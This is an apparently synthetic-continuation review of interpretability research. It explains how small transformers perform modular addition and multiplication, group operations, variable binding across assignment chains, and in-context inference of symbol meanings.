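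More frequencies help here too, because numbers that lie far apart on one circle are close together on another. At k = 2, the right answer for 2 + 6 scores 0.90. The Pizza depends on multiple frequencies more than the Clock does. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings of their fixed-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy dropped to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while their ordinary network got every pair right. When one circle was isolated in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

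Zhong and colleagues also trained networks whose attention weights mixed learned and constant values. Networks with a small learned share used the Pizza algorithm and those with a large share used the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed a larger learned share to use the Clock. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, on different circles.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task met the researchers' criterion for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others had embeddings along lines or more complicated curves. The criterion is strict, so some of the excluded networks may still have used Fourier features in a less regular arrangement, but the analysis by Nanda and colleagues does not describe every network that can add.

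### One algorithm or two

Two later papers by an overlapping group of researchers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked at the input to each neuron, before the ReLU. In the first layer of Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs alike, nearly every neuron received a sum of two waves:

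`cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)`

φ and φ′ are shifts specific to the neuron. Nothing in this input multiplies a by b. The product appears when the neuron applies its non-linear function, which is easiest to see if that function is a square:

`(cos x + cos y)² = cos²x + cos²y + cos(x+y) + cos(x−y)`

With x = wa and y = wb, the third term is the wave the network needs. ReLU has a component that, like a square, gives the same output for an input and its negative. To test whether this component was enough, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with ReLU and then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with an absolute value, a square or a fourth power. It fell to about 4%, the chance level for their modulus of 23, with a cube or no non-linearity.

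Nanda and colleagues described neurons as containing products, which appears to conflict with the account by McCracken and colleagues. Part of this apparent conflict arises because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs.

McCracken and colleagues compare the overall method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For instance, 21 is the only number from 0 to 65 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 6 and 10 when divided by 11. In a network that adds modulo 66, the response of a neuron with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it is the same for all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. A prime modulus has no exact groups of this kind, but each wave is still high at a certain set of numbers. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different set, and the answer is the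 number that is in all the sets.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula gives at least a 50% chance that four randomly chosen frequencies will put the right answer's score at least 0.4 above every other answer's, if each wave has an amplitude of 1. The five frequencies Nanda and colleagues found are consistent with this, and McCracken and colleagues saw logarithmic growth in networks trained on moduli of very different sizes. One exception is a plain MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learns every available frequency. The researchers don't know why adding embeddings or a second layer reduces these to a handful.

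In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped the neurons of each network by frequency and examined the shape that the inputs to each group form across all pairs of numbers. If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the shape has to be the Pizza's disc of midpoints. They found the disc in networks with fixed attention and in networks with ordinary attention, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in each. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Only an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, had inputs that formed a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring), which keeps the angles of a and b separate.

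The two groups measured different things. Zhong and colleagues compared the logits and how they respond to changes in the embeddings, and found clear differences between the networks. On their scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean that the score of the right answer depends heavily on a − b, the Pizza network had 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared what enters the MLP and found almost no difference. Their evidence that ordinary attention does not add the angles by itself is strong, because it comes from hundreds of trained networks. Even with a disc at the MLP's input, though, networks can still differ in how well the later steps remove the dependence on a − b. The names Clock and Pizza may be more useful for describing such differences of degree than for labeling two separate algorithms.

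Fixing attention removed the grokking delay in Yildirim's experiments, even though Zhong and colleagues found Pizzas in models with fixed attention. This is hard to reconcile with Yildirim's explanation of the delay. Yildirim regards the Pizza as a fragmented solution that relies heavily on memorisation, and suggests that the freedom to form it prolongs the delay.

### How training picks the frequencies

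When the modulus is prime, nothing in the task favours frequency 14 over frequency 15, and networks trained from different random starts end up with different sets of frequencies. In a small network without attention that adds modulo 23 and has 512 hidden neurons, He and colleagues traced the choice of frequencies to the starting weights.

Any list of 23 weights is a mixture of waves at the 11 possible frequencies plus a constant. At the start of training, each neuron's input weights and output weights both contain all 11 frequencies at random strengths. By the end, each neuron has one frequency left, and the shift of its output wave is exactly twice the shift of its input wave. If a neuron's input waves are shifted by φ, the useful part of its output, the wave in a + b, is shifted by 2φ. The output weights must have the same 2φ shift for the scores to peak at the right candidate.

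He and colleagues found that when the starting weights are small, the strengths of the frequencies in a neuron grow independently of each other. A frequency's strength grows quickly if its output shift is already close to twice its input shift, and slowly or not at all if it isn't. Training also gradually moves the shifts towards this relation. Growth speeds up as the strength increases, so small initial differences become large, and the frequency that starts with the largest strength and the smallest mismatch comes to dominate the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. They prove it for neurons that square their input and extend part of the analysis to ReLU.

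The mechanism determines which frequency each neuron ends up with. It doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues' network used so few frequencies, since the 512 neurons in He and colleagues' network settled on frequencies independently and covered all 11. That second network had no trainable embeddings, which fits the pattern that McCracken and colleagues observed but couldn't explain. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that in studies of modular addition, the output weights typically look organised before the embeddings stabilise, so the embeddings may settle last.

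A single neuron gives a poor answer because its output contains unwanted waves that depend on its own shift. In a large network, the shifts at each frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so the unwanted waves cancel. He and colleagues show that when the neurons square their inputs and all frequencies are equally represented, the logits have a tall peak at a + b and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the logits are proportional to 2.5 for the right answer, 1; 0.75 for 6 (twice 3) and for 3 (twice 5, modulo 7); and −1 for the other four candidates. The two false peaks are a remnant of the Pizza algorithm's dependence on a − b. They never exceed the true peak, and larger weights make the difference in probability as large as training requires.

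He and colleagues also observed grokking when they trained on 75% of the pairs. Their network first adds the embeddings of the two numbers, so it can't distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3, and a pair that appears in both orders in the training set counts twice. The network learned these pairs first. Its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero for a while, and it memorised them later. He and colleagues divide the generalisation that followed into two stages. In the first, each neuron's leading frequency keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and test loss falls steeply. In the second, weight decay dominates and accuracy slowly rises to 100%. In Nanda and colleagues' network, by contrast, the weights were already shrinking before test loss improved, so the timing varies with the set-up even when the forces are the same.

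### Multiplication

Multiplication modulo a prime looks much less regular than addition. Multiplying by 3 modulo 7 sends 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 to 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4, which is not an obvious rotation of the original order. Earlier studies by Doshi and colleagues and by Furuta and colleagues reported that networks solve this task with a dense spectrum, meaning they use all frequencies, which suggested a different and messier algorithm than the one for addition.

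Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that the researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and there is a version for remainders. The powers of 3 modulo 7 run through every number except 0:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The discrete logarithm of a number is its exponent in this table. We can multiply 4 by 5 by adding their exponents, which are also 4 and 5, to get 9. Exponents wrap around at 6 because 3⁶ is 1 modulo 7, so 9 becomes 3. The number with exponent 3 is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 4 × 5 = 20 and 20 − 14 = 6.

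A network can therefore multiply with the circuit it would use for addition if it places the numbers around the circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. This order is no harder to learn than the usual one, because each number is a separate token. But if a researcher plots the embeddings in order from 1 to 6, the smooth wave is shuffled, which spreads it over many frequencies.

Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 with the same architecture and settings as Nanda and colleagues, leaving out 0 because it has no logarithm. It too memorised first and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen measured how concentrated the embedding's frequencies were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The coefficient was 0.07 with the numbers in ordinary order and 0.58 with them sorted by discrete logarithm, where frequencies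 2, 8, 47 and 56 stood out. After sorting, 496 of the 512 neurons responded almost entirely to a single frequency, whereas none did before.

Exponents in this task wrap around at 112, which has many divisors, and three of the four frequencies divide it exactly. This fits the preference for such frequencies that McCracken and colleagues saw in networks trained modulo 66, though four frequencies from one network are weak evidence. The wave at frequency 56 only distinguishes even exponents from odd ones, and the numbers with even exponents are exactly the squares modulo 113.

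The result comes from a short, single-author workshop paper, and the evidence is patterns in weights and activations. Nguyen reports no ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues, so the claim that the network relies on these four frequencies is less secure than the similar claim for addition. In follow-up experiments, the sparse pattern appeared for ten different primes. For the prime 113, it appeared in about 80% of runs from random starts. Nguyen doesn't report what happened in the other 20%, which might have failed to generalise or might have learned another method. The dense spectrum is still a useful warning, because the earlier measurements were correct and only the conclusion about the algorithm was wrong.

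### Operations where order matters

Addition and multiplication both reduce to rotations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) examines what networks do when the operation is not a rotation. It uses groups, which are sets with an associative operation that can always be undone. The main example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the result of doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

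They proposed that networks assign a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. Such an assignment is called a representation. For modular addition, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations with entries cos(wa) and sin(wa), and multiplying two of them reproduces the identities at the start of this section. To score a candidate c, the network multiplies the combined matrix by the inverse of the matrix for c and adds up the diagonal entries. The sum is largest when c is the right answer, because the two matrices then cancel out. For addition, the sum equals 2 cos(w(a+b−c)).

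The group of 120 rearrangements has seven basic representations, and the network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed relied on two of them. One is a single number, +1 or −1, which records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they have 1 + 16 = 17 entries, and the embeddings occupied 17 of a possible 120 dimensions. The two representations explained 85% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only their contribution lowered the loss by 70%.

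Other networks used different representations and learned them in a different order. Chughtai and colleagues take this as evidence for a weak form of universality, the idea that different networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar solutions. We can use theory to list the possible circuits, but not to predict which of them a particular network will learn.

Researchers also disagree about how networks learn to combine rearrangements. Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on this task under the same conditions and, according to McCracken and colleagues, found circuits based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group, like the numbers that share a remainder modulo 6. McCracken and colleagues see this as support for their own account, since the sets of numbers their neurons pick out are a looser kind of coset, but they tested it only on modular addition. The figures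 Chughtai and colleagues give for the logits can't settle the disagreement, because different computations in the hidden layer could produce the same logits. Yildirim's experiments suggest that rearrangements do require a different computation from addition and multiplication. Fixing the length of the residual stream removed the delay before networks generalised on addition and multiplication, but it prevented generalisation on rearrangements. Every network reached perfect accuracy on its training pairs, but none learned to combine new pairs within the training time.

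## How transformers find what a symbol stands for

In modular addition, the token 17 means the same number in every problem, so training can store its place on the circle in the embedding table. In *Assign and Add*, the letter f may be 17 in one problem and 53 in the next, so the network has to find its value in the input instead. Researchers call linking a symbol to its value in the current input variable binding. This is easier when the problem states the value, either directly or through other letters, than when it only shows how the symbols behave and the network has to infer the rest.

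### Following a chain of assignments

A hop is one step along a chain of assignments, from a letter to whatever its line assigns to it. *Assign and Add* never needs more than one hop per operand. Wu and colleagues trained their network on 17-line programs that need between one and four. A shortened program looks like this:

```
k = 3
m = k
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line asks for z. Finding its value takes three hops, z → q → b → 8, and the lines for k and m are a distractor chain. The network has 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers with eight heads each. It started from random weights and trained on 450,000 such programs, with no English or ordinary code. After training, it answered more than 99.9% of test programs correctly. A second network did about as well even though its training programs left out 10% of the combinations of letters and numbers, so memorised pairs can't explain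 the result.

To find where the value travels, Wu and colleagues used activation patching, with a second program that differs only in the number at the root of the chain, say 5 instead of 8. For three-hop programs like this one, the value moves through the following positions (6.5 means head 5 in layer 6):

| Position of the value | Layers where patching works | Heads that bring it there |
|---|---|---|
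| 8 in `b = 8` | up to 6 | none, it starts there |
| b in `q = b` | 7 and 8 | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
| q in `z = q` | 8 and 9 | mainly 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| z in the question | 10 | mainly 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| the final colon | after 11 | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

The value moves down the program, from each line to the next line that uses it. At the b in `q = b`, the network finds the earlier line that assigned b and copies its value. It then does the same for q. Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops, so the network reuses some of its components instead of learning each hop separately.

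For such a lookup to work, the position of the 8 in `b = 8` must hold both the number and the letter it belongs to. Wu and colleagues used linear classifiers to select 10 directions that predict the number and 26 that predict the letter in the network's 512-dimensional residual stream. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the predicted effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the letter directions did so in 87.08%. The letter works like a memory address and the number like the contents stored there.

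Because of causal masking, the network's computation on the first 16 lines can't depend on the question, which comes last. A network that resolves z on z's own line therefore has to resolve the distractor chains as well, since nothing before the question identifies them as distractors.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the network tracks only the relevant bindings. The evidence for that conclusion is a set of probes trained to read the current values of all 26 letters from the vector at a line break. In the best layer, they got 30.87% of the assigned values right and the complete list right in 8.90% of cases. So no single line break stores the whole state of the program, but the network could still hold all the values, each on its own line.

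### A shortcut that survived training

For the first 800 training steps, the network got about 12% of programs right, hardly better than picking one of the ten digits at random. It had only learned that the answer is a number. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed near that level until about step 14,000. During this phase, the network mostly answered with the number on line 1 or line 2. It solved more than 90% of programs with the answer on line 1 and about 65% of those with the answer on line 2. Accuracy then jumped again to 99% and finished above 99.9%. Five more runs from other random starts went through the same three phases.

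The shortcut worked well because the generator favours long chains, which tend to start in the first lines. In 70% of programs, line 2 extends the chain from line 1, which gives that chain a head start. The shortcut was least useful for one-hop questions, where the number can be on any line.

The line-2 shortcut faded as the general mechanism developed, but the line-1 shortcut remains in the trained network. In programs with two or more hops and the answer on line 1, the number reaches the final colon in the first layers without passing through the chain. Patching the colon at layer 2 changed the answer in over 80% of programs with the answer on line 1, and this held for the rest of training. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism developed on top of the shortcut and overrides it when the chain leads to another line. They contrast this with the usual account of grokking, in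 which a general method replaces an earlier, superficial one.

Tests on programs of other lengths reveal the line-1 shortcut. In every training program, the number on line 1 is exactly 64 tokens before the final colon. Wu and colleagues tested programs with 2 to 25 lines and found that accuracy stayed high if the answer was on line 2 or later. If it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 or longer than 17 lines, as would be expected if the shortcut depended on distance.

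Training may have left this mechanism in place because the network hardly made any errors by the end, so there was little pressure to change anything. Weight decay can remove a redundant mechanism, as it did with the memorised answers in Nanda and colleagues' network, but Wu and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.0001. Repeating the run with stronger weight decay would test this explanation.

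One possible explanation for why the general mechanism came so late is that easy patterns delay the learning of harder ones, as Zhao and Du (2026) argue in *Syntax vs. Semantics*. Part of their argument is that, because an attention head uses a softmax, the training signal for a position's score is proportional to the attention weight the position already has. If a head scores an equals sign 5 points higher than the letter it should read, the letter gets about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the weight, and the signal for learning to read it is correspondingly weak. The head has to put less weight on the equals sign before it can learn much about the letter.

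Zhao and Du tested this on a small transformer trained on synthetic code. Variable lookup appeared earlier when they blocked the training signal from punctuation-like tokens or removed those tokens from the data, and later when they added noise to the signal from variables. This is good evidence that the two signals compete. The measurements fit the theory less well. It predicts that early in training the signal from punctuation should be far larger than the signal from variables, but the two were comparable. In Wu and colleagues' network, the obstacle during the long plateau was probably the habit of reading line 1, since the network had learned the punctuation long before. The argument about attention weights would apply there too, but nobody has tested it on that network.

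### Chains with operators

In LEGO, each variable is plus or minus another one, so each link in the chain can also flip the value's sign. Zhang and colleagues compared BERT and ALBERT on this task. BERT is a 2018 language model without causal masking, so each position can read tokens on both sides. ALBERT is a version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer.

BERT and ALBERT both learned to solve chains of 12 clauses when training covered all 12 variables. Zhang and colleagues then trained them on only the values of the first six variables in each chain and tested them on the rest. BERT did only somewhat better than guessing on the seventh variable. ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth and still better than guessing on the ninth.

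A likely reason is that ALBERT has to perform the same operation in every layer. If that operation resolves the next variable in the chain, adding layers lets the model resolve more variables, much like running a loop for more steps. Probes on each layer supported this explanation. In ALBERT, the layer at which a probe could read a variable's value rose roughly in step with the variable's place in the chain, while the relation was less regular in BERT. Randomly varying the number of layers between 6 and 12 during training, which should favour a loop, made ALBERT better at long chains.

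BERT seems to have found a shortcut that avoids following the chain from start to end. In the problem `d = −c; b = −a; c = +b; a = +1`, the two minus signs cancel, so the last variable, d, must be 1. Counting minus signs gives the value at the end of the chain without following any links, and the network can then fill in the other values from both ends. Zhang and colleagues describe a shortcut of this type in the networks that failed on longer chains. It works only if every clause belongs to the same chain, because minus signs in distractors would be counted too.

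In the networks that did handle longer chains, some heads attended to other occurrences of the same letter, anywhere in the input, while others attended to nearby tokens to apply the operation. BERT also did better on longer chains when it started from weights pretrained on ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues give evidence that this is because pretraining had already produced such heads.

### How many hops fit into how many layers

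If a network resolves one hop per layer, it needs at least as many layers as hops. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* tested this on LEGO by training networks with different numbers of layers on chains of four variables. ALBERT needed at least four layers to get the fourth variable right, and with six or more it was also nearly perfect on a fifth, which it had not seen in training. BERT managed the fourth variable with only two layers if it had enough heads, but it generally failed on the fifth. BERT's success with fewer layers suggests that it didn't follow the chain.

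The shortcut was also hard to unlearn. In another experiment, the networks first learned several operations separately and then had to combine them in one chain. Both ALBERT and BERT failed at first. Training on data that gradually mixed the operations enabled ALBERT to succeed, but BERT kept using the shortcut.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found the same layer-by-layer pattern when the network had learned the facts in training instead of reading them in the input. Changing the first entity in the chain had the most effect in layer 1, changing the second had the most effect in layers 2 and 3, and so on. The paper also proves that the number of layers, multiplied by the network's width, the number of heads and the bits of numerical precision, has to grow at least in proportion to the number of hops. The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend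 on the entity in the question. Attention in real transformers does depend on the input, so faster methods may be possible. The proof also covers the worst case, so some sets of relations may allow solutions with few layers.

One such method doubles the distance with every layer. Suppose that in each layer, every line looks up the letter on its right and replaces it with whatever that letter's own line currently holds:

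```
start           b = 8    q = b    z = q    m = z
after 1 layer   b = 8    q = 8    z = b    m = q
after 2 layers  b = 8    q = 8    z = 8    m = 8
```

Finding m takes four hops but only two layers. Three layers would be enough for eight hops and four layers for 16. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* studies a retrieval task in which the minimum number of layers also grows with the logarithm of the input size. Its small networks learned the task only when the training data contained an implicit curriculum, so training may not produce a shallow solution even when one exists.

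It isn't clear which method Wu and colleagues' network uses. In the table above, it seems to follow one hop per layer. But when the answer wasn't on the first two lines, the network also did well on chains of up to 13 hops, although it had never seen more than four in training. It has 12 layers and does most of its chain-following in layers 6 to 10, so it can't have followed 13 hops at one hop per layer.

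Patching gives an incomplete picture of longer chains. In four-hop programs, it finds the value at the second position in the chain but largely not at later ones. The value may skip those positions, or it may travel by several routes at once, so that patching one of them has little effect. The 13-hop test may be easier than it sounds, because if the programs still had 16 assignments, at most three lines lay outside the chain, leaving few wrong numbers to choose from.

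The limit on hops applies only to answers produced in one pass through the layers. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, the network writes out the value of each variable in turn, so each new value is one step from the last. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) studies transformers that instead run the same layers repeatedly, as ALBERT does. It treats handling chains longer than those in training as a separate challenge, which it calls depth extrapolation.

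### Symbols whose meaning the network must infer

In all these tasks, the input gives the value of each letter. Todd and colleagues removed this information by changing what their 16 letters stand for in every sequence. A sequence consists of up to 200 facts such as `km = a`, which means that combining k with m gives a, and the network must complete the last one.

The operations come from groups. Some amount to addition modulo a number from 3 to 10. The others combine rotations and reflections of a triangle, square or pentagon, and their order can change the result. One sequence may mix several groups, each with its own letters. The main network has four layers with eight attention heads each.

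Suppose the operation is addition modulo 4, and the generator has made d stand for 0, k for 1, m for 2 and a for 3. The network never sees these numbers. Todd and colleagues considered five rules that could still lead to the answer, and built a test set for each. The examples here use the letters just described, and the accuracies are for sequences of 50 and 100 facts:

| Rule | Known facts | Question | Answer | 50 facts | 100 facts |
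|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | km = a | km = | a | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Commutative copying | km = a | mk = | a | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Identity recognition | dk = k | dm = | m | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Cancellation | mk = a, mm = d, aa = m | ma = | k | 97.0% | 92.0% |
| Association | mk = a, mm = d, dk = k | ma = | k | 60.2% | 56.5% |

**Copying.** The head that copies repeated facts also handles reversed ones. Patching it raised the probability of the right answer by 0.48 on average for reversed facts, about half as much as for exact repeats. The head copies answers whether or not they are correct. When Todd and colleagues inserted a repeated fact with a wrong answer, the head raised the logits of both the wrong answer and the right one. It also copies from reversed facts in the groups of rotations and reflections, where km and mk can differ. The letter it promotes there is right only 32.5%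 of the time, so other parts of the network have to correct it.

**Identity recognition** relies on the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged, as 0 does in addition. The fact `dk = k` shows that d is the identity, so `dm` must be m. One head in the last layer raises the logits of both letters in the question. The copying head then attends to earlier facts that reveal the identity and lowers the identity's logit, which leaves the other letter as the answer.

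Todd and colleagues tested the first step by finding a direction in the activations that separates identity problems from the rest. When they shifted the activations of 5,000 other problems in this direction, the network answered with one of the two letters in the question 99.2% of the time, but didn't reliably prefer either. When they also inserted a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the identity, the network answered with the right-hand letter in 96.1% of cases. When the false fact made the right-hand letter look like the identity instead, it answered with the left-hand letter in 79.6% of cases.

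**Cancellation.** In the table of a group, each element appears exactly once in every row and every column, as digits do in a sudoku. To find `ma`, the network can list the letters that have appeared in facts with m or a, here d, k, m and a. The facts `mk = a` and `mm = d` are in the same row as `ma` and rule out a and d. The fact `aa = m` is in the same column and rules out m, which leaves k as the answer.

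The network keeps the lists of candidates and excluded letters in two different parts of its activations, each with about 16 dimensions. Swapping the part with the candidates between two sequences produced the predicted answer in 99.9% of cases. Two heads in the last layer help exclude letters by lowering the logits of the letters they read. One reads mostly the answers of facts with the same left letter, and the other reads mostly the answers of facts with the same right letter.

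Accuracy on the cancellation problems was 57% with five facts, rose to 97% with 50, and fell to 76% with 200. A lack of practice may explain the decline, because copying is enough to solve about 90% of ordinary problems with 200 facts.

**Association.** This rule combines several facts. Since a = mk, the question `ma` is the same as m(mk), which equals (mm)k. Substituting `mm = d` gives dk, which is k. The network is about 60% accurate, which Todd and colleagues describe as partial learning. It may apply the rule some of the time, but partial cancellation could produce a similar accuracy. In the example, `mk = a` and `mm = d` rule out two of the four letters, and a guess between the remaining two would be right half the time.

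Adding layers didn't clearly help. In a comparison of network sizes, accuracy on association problems was 78.1% with two layers, 85.9% with four and 51.6% with eight. These figures vary too much to treat the main network's 60% as a fixed limit, but they don't suggest that it fails because it has too few layers.

The rules emerge in a similar order in different training runs. The network first learns where the equals signs and commas go. It then learns which letters belong to the same group, and to raise the logits of both letters in the question. Raising both logits is enough to solve about half of the identity problems. The network learns copying next, then identity recognition and cancellation together, and finally how to solve some of the association problems. Like Wu and colleagues' network, it keeps using its early partial solutions. Raising both letters' logits works poorly by itself,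 but works well once another head can lower the logit of the identity.

### How much the rules explain

Todd and colleagues also wrote programs for the five rules and counted how many problems each could solve, applying each rule only to the problems that earlier ones had left unsolved. On ordinary sequences, averaged over different numbers of facts, the rules cover 90.4% of problems, mostly through copying, and the network solves 92.4%. On problems where neither kind of copying is possible, identity recognition covers 28.7%, cancellation another 39.1% and association another 16.9%, for a total of 84.7%, while the network solves 87.3%. The network does slightly better than the rules in both cases, and Todd and colleagues say it may have other mechanisms they missed.

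The true gap is probably larger, because coverage measures what a rule could solve if applied perfectly, and the network doesn't apply association perfectly. If its accuracies with 50 facts carried over to the problems without copying, the three rules would account for about 76.5% of those problems, about 11 points below the network's actual accuracy. This estimate is rough because the special test sets differ from ordinary problems. Some of the difference may come from guessing among the few letters that cancellation leaves, especially since the reported gap is mostly in sequences with few facts, where cancellation often leaves more than one letter.

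### Relational rules in place of circles

Todd and colleagues contrast these rules with the Fourier features that networks learn when each token has a fixed meaning. If k stands for 1 in one sequence and for a reflection in the next, its embedding can't store a useful angle. A network could still compute the angles from earlier facts in the sequence and then add by rotation, so the absence of angles in the embeddings doesn't rule out this method.

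The weak results on association are better evidence. Rotations are automatically associative. If a network had placed the letters of a cyclic group on a circle, it could answer `ma` by adding two angles, and association problems would be no harder for it than the others. But association problems are the only kind on which this network does badly at both 50 and 100 facts.

The network also works with structures it never saw in training. It was nearly perfect on the eight-element groups that Todd and colleagues had left out of training. They also tested it on quasigroups, whose tables have the sudoku property but need not be associative or have an identity. On new quasigroup problems, the network never got more than about 50% right. But on problems where cancellation leaves only one letter, its accuracy reached 100% with around 50 facts, even though a quasigroup's table generally isn't based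 on a rotation.

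## How variable lookup and addition are combined in one network

*Assign and Add* requires variable lookup and addition on a circle. Exoo and colleagues kept the network simple enough to follow both steps in the weights. They left out biases and normalisation. They also left out the MLP that would normally follow the first attention layer, because the network didn't need it, so the only MLP comes after the second attention layer.

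### One problem, layer by layer

Without its opening padding, the first sample problem is:

```
position   4   5   6   7   8   9  10  11  12  13  14  15
token      c   1   .   f  17   a  42   .   +   f  19   =
```

In layer 1, every assigned number attends to the letter just before it. The QK circuit produces this pattern by combining three effects: number tokens attend more to letters, positions 0 to 11 attend more to letters, and positions further to the right receive more attention. For the 42 at position 10, the possible letters are c, f and a, and a receives the most attention because it is immediately to the left.

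The equals sign attends to f and 19 in the same layer. The OV circuit changes the vectors as it copies them, turning the embedding of f into a different vector that serves as a label. This label is now both at position 8, together with the number 17, and at the equals sign.

Layer 2 compares labels. The score between two labels is highest when they come from the same letter, so the equals sign attends to position 8 and copies 17. The 19 needs no lookup. In their theoretical analysis, Exoo and colleagues describe the equals sign as finding such numbers by attending more to number tokens and more to operand positions. The 19 at position 14 is a number in an operand position, while the f at position 13 is not a number and the irrelevant 42 at position 10 is not in an operand position.

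The equals sign now holds a vector for 17 plus a vector for 19, and the MLP has to turn this into 36. Each neuron receives a sum of two waves, one for each number, the same form McCracken and colleagues found in networks that only add. The example neuron in the paper has frequency 11, which puts 17 at 10/59 of a turn around the circle, because 11 × 17 = 187 and 187 − 3 × 59 = 10. By the same calculation, 19 is at 32/59. The two angles add up to 42/59 of a turn, the position of 36.

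### One adder or two

The network has only one MLP, so problems with and without letters both have to use it. Exoo and colleagues tested whether its 512 neurons split into two groups, one that adds numbers from the operand slots and another that adds numbers from the assignments. They compared the MLP's inputs for the two kinds of problem by taking pairs with the same sum, such as `b 3 + b 4 =` and `+ 3 4 =`, and measuring the cosine similarity of the vectors at the equals sign just before the MLP. This similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was high for problems that shared a sum and much lower for problems that didn't.

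The two formats could have looked different, because in the first problem the equals sign has also picked up a label for b. They look alike, so the label must be small compared with the number vectors by the time the MLP reads the stream.

They then tested the adder separately from the rest of the network. For every pair of numbers, they passed both embeddings through the second OV circuit, added the results, and fed the sum into the MLP and the unembedding. This test used no attention weights or letters. The isolated circuit got all but two of the 3,481 pairs right (99.94%).

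Together, these tests make a shared adder very likely. One could test this directly by patching the vector before the MLP from `+ 17 19 =` into a problem with letters. Given how similar the vectors are, the network would very likely answer 36.

Networks don't always share an operation in this way. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to compute two sums modulo 100, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. They froze the trained weights, searched for the subset needed for a + b, and removed it. Accuracy on c + d was still 94% in a feedforward network and 100% in an LSTM, an older type of network that processes its input step by step, so both networks had learned addition separately for each sum.

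Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are the same. *Assign and Add* fits this conclusion, because the same OV circuit always moves both numbers to the equals sign, and the model always outputs the answer at that position. A transformer also applies the same MLP weights at every position, which favours sharing within a layer. A deeper network that needs some sums in early layers and others in late ones would be a harder test, because it might well learn a separate adder for each.

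### Sums and letter positions that were new to the network

By the end of training, the network solved more than 98% of test problems with zero, one or two letters. Its accuracy was 99.4% on problems whose pair of numbers never appeared in training, and 99.6% on problems with a letter in a slot where that letter never appeared in training.

The paper doesn't say whether removing 1 + 3 from the training data also removes 3 + 1, and the mechanism makes this omission more important. The adder receives the sum of two vectors, which is the same in either order. If 3 + 1 was in the training data, then 1 + 3 was new to the network as a whole but not to the adder. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues built this symmetry into one of their networks, whose MLP receives only the sum of the two embeddings.

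If the researchers removed each ordered pair independently, about 326 of the roughly 1,044 missing pairs would have no mirror image in the training data. If the test also covered all removed pairs evenly, the network would have got about 98% of these 326 right even if every error fell on them. Under these assumptions, mirror images can't account for its success.

They do affect the estimate that the network needs about a quarter of the pairs to generalise. A random quarter of the ordered pairs includes about 44% of the unordered pairs in at least one order, so for the adder the requirement could be closer to a half than a quarter. Exoo and colleagues also measured accuracy after a fixed 30,000 steps. Networks with barely enough data often generalise late, so longer training might lower the threshold.

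The test with new letter positions is easier than it sounds because addition is commutative. A network that has learned `14 + b` has learned a sum equal to `b + 14`. This network also discards the order of the operands in layer 1, where the equals sign copies both through the same OV circuit. It can look up b from either slot as long as it attends to b there. New letter positions would be a harder test in subtraction, because the network would have to keep track of which number came from which slot.

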